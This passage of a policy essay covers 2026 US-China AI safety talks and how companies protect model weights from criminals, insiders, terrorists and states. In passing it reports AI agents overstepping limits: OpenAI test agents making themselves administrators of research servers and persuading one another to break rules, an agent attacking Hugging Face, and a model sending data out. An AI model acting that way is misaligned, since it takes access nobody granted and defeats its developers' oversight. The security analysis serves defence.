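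Bessent also made the China argument in the same interview. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead and doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. In June he went further, saying that the greatest AI risk was China overtaking the United States and that America therefore had to stay ahead, according to the Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*.

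Someone can consistently believe that a gang with Mythos would be dangerous and that a Chinese lead would be worse. But Bessent put China first when he ranked the dangers, and that ranking matters when keeping models from criminals conflicts with staying ahead of China, for instance if securing a model properly would delay the next one. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

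The May statement is also limited evidence of what persuades officials, because Bessent may have cited non-state thieves to suit the meeting. An American official can't ask Beijing to help stop Chinese espionage, and non-state thieves are almost the only kind that the two governments can discuss as a common enemy.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Chinese government confirmed the talks in broader terms. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, and that he spoke of development, governance and the well-being of the international community. The White House had not yet formally announced anything.

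The table follows the subject from there.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Subject, as officials described it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Bessent announces a protocol in Beijing | Keeping models from non-state actors |
| 20 September | Bessent meets Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposes an alert system | AI incidents that could affect national security |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce an alert channel and a November round of talks | Risks and benefits of AI |
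| 3 October | Bessent describes the talks in an interview | Uncontrolled agents; cyber and biological threats from non-state actors |
| 10 November | Bessent previews the next summit | Testing before release, human control, alerts about incidents |
| 20 November | Bessent reports on the Shenzhen summit | Human involvement in military decisions |

Accounts of the September summit in Washington differ partly because they date from different days. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. By the next day both governments had announced the alert channel and the November round, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) still reported no major breakthroughs. *Urgent* (2026), a notice of a few sentences from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention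 non-state actors.

The dialogue began before November. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks in September the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held one in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, so the ministry presumably meant the first under the current trade consultations.

Bessent told Mike Allen on *The Axios Show* that the September discussions had still covered the non-state threat, along with AI agents that nobody controls (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). But officials did not include the non-state threat in the results they announced. Before Shenzhen, Bessent promised an exchange of testing methods and a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).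 Afterwards, the achievement he described was an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). News reports may leave out parts of the talks.

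None of the announced results concerns the security of weights. The alert channel comes closest, since one government could use it to warn the other that a dangerous model had leaked. Such a warning would be hard to give, because if Washington told Beijing that a gang had stolen an American model, Chinese intelligence would also learn that a copy was available and whom to buy it from.

Analysts had doubts about the channel even for simpler emergencies. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the arrangement left out the private sector. That gap is serious for theft, because the company is usually the first to know that something is wrong.

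The protocol also had a problem that guarding American weights can't solve. In the Axios interview, Bessent complained that Chinese open-weight models are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and come without guardrails. If so, non-state actors already have models nearly as powerful as the ones he wanted to keep from them. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he expected the September talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models, but neither government has announced any limit on publishing weights.

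In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the US should not press China on open models. They say Beijing would see the pressure as a way to hold back Chinese industry, and that it would be awkward coming from an administration that encourages open models at home.

By November, Bessent was arguing that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. An official can evidently accept that attackers misuse freely available models and conclude from this that America must beat China.

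### Scholars agree more easily than senators

The Brookings essays on non-state risks, which came out of an unofficial dialogue held with Tsinghua University since October 2019, show how far American and Chinese specialists can agree. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, argues that this subject should be politically easier than most because each side would be restricting third parties rather than its own AI development. Qi Haotian writes that to succeed, the two governments should work on specific dangers, such as attacks on banks or misuse of biology, should start with small steps, and should avoid rules that hold back ordinary development.

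The same essays contain most of the doubts. Zheng thinks two countries are too few, because attackers will go wherever the rules are weakest. Nuclear controls kept bombs from terrorists largely by making each state responsible for companies and materials on its own territory, and he doesn't think that system would work for something as cheap and widespread as AI. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings accepts Kyle Chan's proposals but points out that computers and biology laboratories are much harder to inspect than missile sites. He thinks the measures can work only if the major powers act together instead of using the technology against each other.

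Chan had proposed an emergency hotline, and the two governments agreed on something similar in September. That doesn't show the essays influenced them, since hotlines are a standard idea from the Cold War. The contributors are also scholars who chose to join a dialogue about cooperation, so their agreement is weak evidence about the views of officials who would never attend one.

Officials in Washington were more divided. Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks in May. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them because he thought the two leading countries needed some agreed limits. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and expected the talks to involve theft of intellectual property.

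Neither of the two more favourable senators repeated Bessent's reason. Kim spoke of his concerns about AI in general, and Lankford of threats to each country's culture. Blumenthal had pressed Meta in 2023 about the risks of the LLaMA leak, which made the model's weights available to anyone. He evidently takes that danger seriously, but when the remedy was cooperation with China, he thought first of Chinese theft. Three quotations can't show what the Senate thinks, but they suggest that officials judge a reason partly by the policy attached to it.

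Other officials see the subject almost entirely as a contest with China. In June, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office.

Not all hawks reject cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls but still thinks talks on AI safety are possible. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggested that the American and Chinese governments define red lines on matters including model theft and use by non-state actors. This would be closer to a joint commitment on weights than anything the two governments have announced. MacCarthy and Schonander consider it too ambitious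 for now. They favour regular meetings where technical experts share methods without negotiating, partly because the 2024 Geneva talks paired American technical specialists with Chinese political officials and drifted into trade disputes.

### Was it the argument or Mythos?

The argument about non-state actors was years old by May 2026. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been meeting since 2019, and the Geneva talks had produced nothing substantial. Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April, and Bessent announced his protocol five weeks later. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the "turning point" for the talks.

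The officials' behaviour in between supports them. The Miami Herald reported in April that Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had summoned Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to repair their software. Lawder reports that government officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets. A finance minister who has just watched banks rush to fix their systems doesn't need to be persuaded that criminals shouldn't have the model.

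Before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for talks on the same basis. It said that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

Officials have used Mythos as evidence both of the danger of AI in criminal hands and of American superiority. Days after the meeting with the banks, Bessent was asked whether China was catching up. He replied that America was three to six months ahead and pointed to Mythos as a leap in ability. Some of the momentum for cooperation on AI also predated Mythos. Zheng notes that Trump and Xi had already called for more of it when they met in Busan in 2025.

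Bessent also said an incident helped persuade Beijing, telling Axios that the Chinese had realised how powerful their own models were partly after one of them, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He is an American negotiator describing the other side's thinking, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. Brown's article points to a different Chinese worry, that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information.

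The attack on Hugging Face had a similar effect in Congress, where it prompted Representative Subramanyam to seek new language on containing models. Events influence officials on China too. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, soon after press reports of suspected Chinese spying connected with Nvidia. Beijing calls the allegations groundless, and the timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the decision.

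If events do matter more than framing, the lack of a confirmed theft by a gang or a terrorist group makes the reasons other than China less persuasive. The China argument can draw on decades of espionage cases in other industries. People worried about criminals can cite Mythos and Hugging Face, which show what a powerful model can do, but neither involved stolen weights. An official could take both seriously and decide that the answer is to patch software.

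### What officials have been willing to impose

The measures that governments have forced on companies are better evidence of whether officials are persuaded than their statements, because an official can easily agree that a threat is real. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export control law. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. That order and the chip limits of November both cost large American companies sales. By contrast, the talks that began over non-state actors have so far produced a dialogue and a channel for alerts, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

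This suggests that officials in Washington still act more forcefully out of fear of foreign governments than out of fear of criminals or terrorists. Part of the reason is legal. The executive can use export controls within days, but those controls depend on whether the recipient is foreign. A requirement to protect weights from American criminals would need a new law, which Congress has not passed. Export controls can still help against these criminals, though they weren't designed to, because a list of approved American users excludes them along with Chinese companies.

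Outside Washington, the China argument has less of an advantage over other reasons for protecting weights. The European Union and California made binding rules without naming a foreign state, though neither set of rules requires a particular level of security.

Officials can also believe in the threat without believing that government should deal with it. Bessent, for example, is fairly alarmed but leaves the guarding of weights to the companies. He said in the Axios interview that people in the AI companies "have to accept responsibility", that the government's model reviews were voluntary, and that the administration could step in if a company ignored safety concerns. He also said the country should worry more about "resilience and defense".

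An official who wanted to do more would have trouble finding an agency to do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and departments with some part in overseeing frontier AI, including the National Security Agency and the Treasury. None is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release, or talking with China about their risks.

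## Which protections each threat calls for

The US government leaves most of the work of protecting model weights to the companies, so what each company builds depends largely on who it thinks might steal them. A company can already buy most of what it needs to protect against gangs, but protecting against a leading state's best spies requires equipment that nobody sells yet.

### Criminals

Gangs often get in by tricking people. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that may have included teenagers, stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia. Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, writes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that the group got its first access entirely by tricking people.

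RAND's SL2 mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere. At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs, RAND assumes that the attacker already has something unexpected, such as a stolen login or an unknown software flaw. The AI company therefore reduces the number of routes to the weights and puts at least two independent barriers in front of them.

One of the most useful SL3 controls is a narrow interface. Researchers send requests to a small program that runs the model and returns the results but has no command for copying the weights. An intruder who takes over a researcher's laptop can then use the model but can't steal the weights.

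Anthropic (2026) lists other controls it planned in 2024 for its more dangerous models. Staff computers run only software the company has approved, which blocks most malware. Security staff also plant fake weight files where an intruder would look. Employees have no reason to open these files, so alarms from them are rarely false.

If barriers fail independently, an intruder's chances of getting past each one multiply. If each barrier stops nine intruders in ten, two let through one in a hundred, and the four that RAND calls for at SL4 let through one in ten thousand. In practice, a single administrator's password may open several barriers at once, so the gain is smaller.

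Suppliers need comparable security. RAND wants SL3 companies to check everything they buy, including air conditioners. Ladish says Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter partly by breaking into less secure contractors and moving on from there. In 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, probably in the same incident that gave the Discord group access. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, but the route had been open for several weeks.

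The largest cost is staff. Anthropic expected its own standard against non-state thieves to need 5 to 10 per cent of employees, or 250 to 500 people at a company of 5,000. Researchers also lose time waiting for someone to approve new tools. Investigating an alarm can be expensive too, because isolating suspect machines stops their work, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes. Stopping 100,000 H200 chips would waste about $690,000 an hour at late November's rental price.

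SL3 is achievable despite these costs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are roughly at that level, while Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. Both are outside estimates. OpenAI's test agents became administrators of some of its research servers in July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the whole company being at SL3.

### Insiders

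RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The main remedies are to give fewer people access and to require a second person's agreement.

The table reuses Nevo's illustrative figure of a 2 per cent chance that any one person with access would leak. If making a copy always takes two people, a leak can happen only when both are willing.

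| People with access | Chance that at least one would leak | Chance that at least two would leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |

Two-person approval probably works better than the right-hand column suggests, because two willing people would also have to find each other, but it is less effective if the second person approves requests without reading them.

In Anthropic's plan, nobody has standing permission to read the weights. An employee who needs them gets temporary permission by giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval, and confirming the request with a physical security key. Logs record who opened what, but they deter people only if someone reads them and the people they track can't edit them. RAND recommends using hardware to protect the logs at SL4.

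AI agents with access to the weights are also insiders. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by its staff and AI systems. An agent shouldn't count as the second approver for a copy of itself, since OpenAI's agents persuaded one another to break rules.

Some of RAND's experts thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impossible. Narrow interfaces make this dispute less important, because most researchers need to run a model but don't need the weights file. Approvals mainly slow down the people who study or modify the weights directly.

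### Terrorists

A company that worries mainly about terrorists can test each model for abilities that would help with a mass-casualty attack, and heavily guard only the models that cross a threshold. The tests have to use a version of the model without refusals, since a thief would remove the refusals.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need stronger protection, but it couldn't rule that out. ASL-3 combines filters on the product with security for the weights.

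Capability triggers save money, but they depend on good tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Safeguards can also lapse after a trigger has worked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, notes a gap in Anthropic's filters that went unnoticed for eleven months.

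A trigger also covers only the abilities that the company chose in advance. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might commit sabotage, and automated research. It has no threshold for hacking, although the 2025 version listed hacking as a possible one under review. A stolen model's advantage over free models is better documented for hacking than for any other ability.

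### Anyone at all

If the danger is that anyone could get the weights, the company has to know where every copy is. Developing a model produces many copies, including versions saved during training, compressed versions for customers and test versions that don't refuse requests. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate way to steal a model. A thief who finds an old version in a forgotten research folder can take it without getting past the security around the main copy.

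The basic controls are a register of copies, storage in only a few places, quick deletion of unneeded copies and strict limits on sending weights to partners. Where a model must run on someone else's machines, confidential computing can help. The chip checks which software is running and decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so even the server's owner should not be able to read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use at the scale of frontier models. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth among the field's most important tasks in 2026, so it evidently still needs work.

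A company that controls every copy of its model may lose customers to open-weight competitors, because some banks, hospitals and governments want to run models on their own machines. The company also has to control its own releases. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 policy that a model with dangerous abilities might be unable to pass the company's safety tests if its weights were published, because users could retrain it.

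### A state's top-priority operation

RAND adds hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4, and its experts argued heatedly about whether they work. A rough calculation supports each side in part. A group of chips producing 3,800 tokens a second, the rate a reseller would need to cover its rent, sends out only about 15 kilobytes of text a second. If hardware capped its output at that rate, copying a 2.8-terabyte model would take almost six years. Compressing the model to one bit per weight would cut that to about nine months. A thief who could use a thousand groups at once would need about two days, even without compression.

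At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except where customers use the model. *Security Architecture*, a chapter of the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, puts them in enclaves, isolated areas that run only the minimum necessary software. Large transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted drives. Where two sites connect, the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a hidden weakness in one isn't enough to expose it.

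Other SL5 measures deal with attacks that gangs rarely attempt. Computers give off electrical and radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so RAND suggests adding noise. Under SL5, guards also supervise everyone who enters, inspectors check devices for tampering, and the company protects executives and others who handle sensitive material.

*Open Questions*, another part of the draft, warns that isolation that relies on moving data on physical drives could severely limit or prevent training spread over distant sites. A company may need to train that way if it can't get enough electricity in one place. The draft also leaves open whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

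Ladish, who wants AI companies to reach SL5, guesses that it would take about a third of a company's budget. That is far above the share of staff that Anthropic expected to need for security against non-state thieves. He also cites RAND's estimate that some of the research could take up to five years.

### Does terrorist-proof security come first?

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks protection against non-state thieves and insiders should come first. In a commentary on the paper, he called SL5 "remarkably daunting" and "arguably much less crucial" than SL3 or SL4. He argues that powerful states can deter one another but nobody can reliably deter terrorists, and that keeping secrets from a superpower would badly slow American companies.

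He is right about the order in which to build defences. A company has to be able to stop a gang before it can stop an intelligence agency, and RAND advises companies to get one level working well before paying for the next. People still disagree about whether SL5 can wait.

One reason not to wait is that a state may lose what it steals. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. A month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. The US government blamed North Korea, but any criminal with an internet connection could have downloaded the tool. The SL5 Task Force gives the spread of unsafe models to "malicious state and non-state actors" as a reason for its work (Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*). So someone who cares only about terrorists still has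 some reason to keep out Chinese spies, though a much weaker one if those spies usually keep their copies secret.

AI is also making weaker attackers more capable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) concludes from cases of misuse that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Defences built to stop gangs in 2024 may therefore not stop them in 2028. This is a reason to go beyond SL3, but it doesn't show that stopping gangs requires SL5.

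The best argument for starting now is that some protections take years to build. The first 43 controls in Thiergart and colleagues' draft focus mainly on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies must plan years ahead. A company that starts building a data centre this year without shielding or secure entrances may have to rebuild it later. RAND recommends starting the slowest measures from higher security levels early if a company will need them within a few years.

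Commercial incentives fit Hendrycks's order. Ladish thinks companies have enough reason of their own to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4, but that a company would fall behind if it paid for SL5 and its competitors didn't. In a separate study of industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND found that overseers had created security rules because they thought market forces alone were insufficient. Protection against gangs and insiders may therefore need only modest pressure on companies, while SL5 probably needs public money or a rule that binds every competitor.

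In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance. Deterrence is different from SL5, and some of the report's authors sell AI security services. Standards work is proceeding on both SL3 and SL5. One session at a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the American standards agency, included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the draft for SL5.

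Hendrycks's ranking is a sensible guide to this year's security budget but a poor one for decisions about buildings and chips that will still be in use in 2030.

### Which thieves the companies plan for

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, ASL-3 weight security should stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with standard methods. The standard excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

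The estimate of ten groups already looks likely to become too low. AI agents can now find previously unknown flaws without human direction, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack, so more groups will probably soon have skills that few had in 2025.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3's coverage of employees to what it calls basic insider risk, meaning risk from people who have no access to systems that process the weights. The standard excludes anyone who has such access or can request it temporarily. This exclusion is odd because Meta and Mistral, the two companies whose restricted weights are known to have leaked, both lost them through people who had permission to hold the file.

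Anthropic left these employees out of scope because its main fear, at that level of capability, was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any customer past the safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. But one employee who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model, and nobody can patch that as a company can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic's approval rules would still hinder such an employee, but the company doesn't promise they would be enough.

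Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. It no longer defines future protection by lists of required controls. It promises to keep security at least as strong as ASL-3, and separately recommends what the whole industry should do:

| If a model could | Thieves the industry should be able to stop | Security Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
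| Replace scarce experts in designing new ones | Well-funded, well-staffed groups | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Any users, including teams backed by top states, and malicious insiders with the highest access | Roughly SL4, with strict internal controls |

The last row again covers trusted employees, whom the 2025 revision excluded, and even includes the chief executive. However, Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the company's announcement, partly explains this by citing RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need government help. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* prefers this honesty to promises that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

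Google DeepMind's framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The argument for the lower level is that the people who would gain most from a stolen model are bad at stealing. That is more true of terrorists than of hackers, since criminal gangs would gain a great deal from a stolen hacking model and are among the most likely to try to steal one.

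The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases security requirements on a model's capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in any of them needs stronger security controls, and one rated "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. High hacking ability therefore triggers protection for the weights, which it doesn't under Anthropic's thresholds. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability.

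xAI's 2025 framework sets its goal by the thief, aiming to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That is close to SL3 in ambition and leaves out states entirely.

The non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many companies promised to develop protections but did not specify them in advance, and some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. The scores measure what companies promise, so actual security could be better or worse.

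### Where the reasons pull apart

The reasons mostly support the same locks and logs, but they lead to different decisions about people, secrecy and which models to guard.

If insiders in general are the worry, it makes more sense to limit everyone's access to the weights than to screen by nationality or family ties. Someone who fears Chinese espionage may want to keep out Chinese nationals and people with family in China, and the threat of pressure on relatives is real. But that screening would miss an American who is in debt, angry or convinced that AI should be free. Limiting access for everyone doesn't require guessing at loyalties, and it drives away fewer researchers. Hendrycks warns, in arguing against a secret national AI project, that many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries and many others would fail to get a security clearance.

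Fear that model weights will spread can justify sharing security methods with Beijing, since a leak from a Chinese company endangers Americans too. Concern about Chinese espionage favours keeping those methods secret. Anthropic's policy offers a compromise in which the leading developers would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights if a credible safety regime bound them all. Today that would mean trusting Chinese companies, which few people in Washington would accept.

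The threats also differ in whether they are reasons against open release. Extortion and insider leaks are not, because once the weights are public, a gang can't demand a ransom for them and an insider has nothing to leak. Terrorism is a reason only if the model has dangerous abilities, while concern about spread calls for a decision about every release.

Each threat also calls for protecting different models. Spies would most want the newest research model, which may never go on sale. Anthropic had no plans in August to release the model it called Model 2, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Blackmailers would want the model that earns the company the most, even if it is harmless. A terrorist could be satisfied with a two-year-old model if it could still help with a virus and no free model could match it. The company would then have to keep guarding its retired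 models or delete them.

Securing model weights does little to prevent distillation, whoever is doing it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary busy customer. If each answer ran to a thousand tokens, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes, a fortieth the size of the 2.8-terabyte model. A limit on outgoing data would not have caught this traffic, because sending answers to customers is the service being sold.

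Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use and checks identities more strictly, but when it banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Just Security therefore proposes sanctions on the companies responsible. Sanctions can hurt a known company with customers and investors, but they would do little against an anonymous gang.

Distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers, matters most to people who worry about China catching up. It also matters to those who fear terrorists, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards and its maker may publish it. The value of distillation is hard to measure from outside, and the copy may be weaker than the original. A company worried about hostile states or the spread of dangerous abilities has to watch its customers as well as protect its weights.

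| Threat | Controls it calls for | What a company would miss if this were its only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | SL3 against outsiders: narrow interfaces, approved software, two independent barriers, checks on suppliers | Trusted staff who leak on principle; dangerous models that would fetch little money |
| Insiders | Few people with access, two-person approval, temporary permission, logs that nobody can edit | Hackers who bypass permissions through software flaws; weak suppliers |
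| Terrorists | Tests for dangerous abilities, with stronger security and filters once a model crosses a threshold | Abilities nobody set a threshold for; valuable models that can't help with weapons |
| Spread to anyone | A register of every copy, few storage sites, confidential computing, rules for release | Sabotage of a model that never leaves the building; the advantage a rival state gains from one secret copy |
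| A state's top-priority operation | SL5: isolated networks, vetted hardware and staff, physical defence | Leaks by staff with no foreign ties; older models that could still help with an attack |
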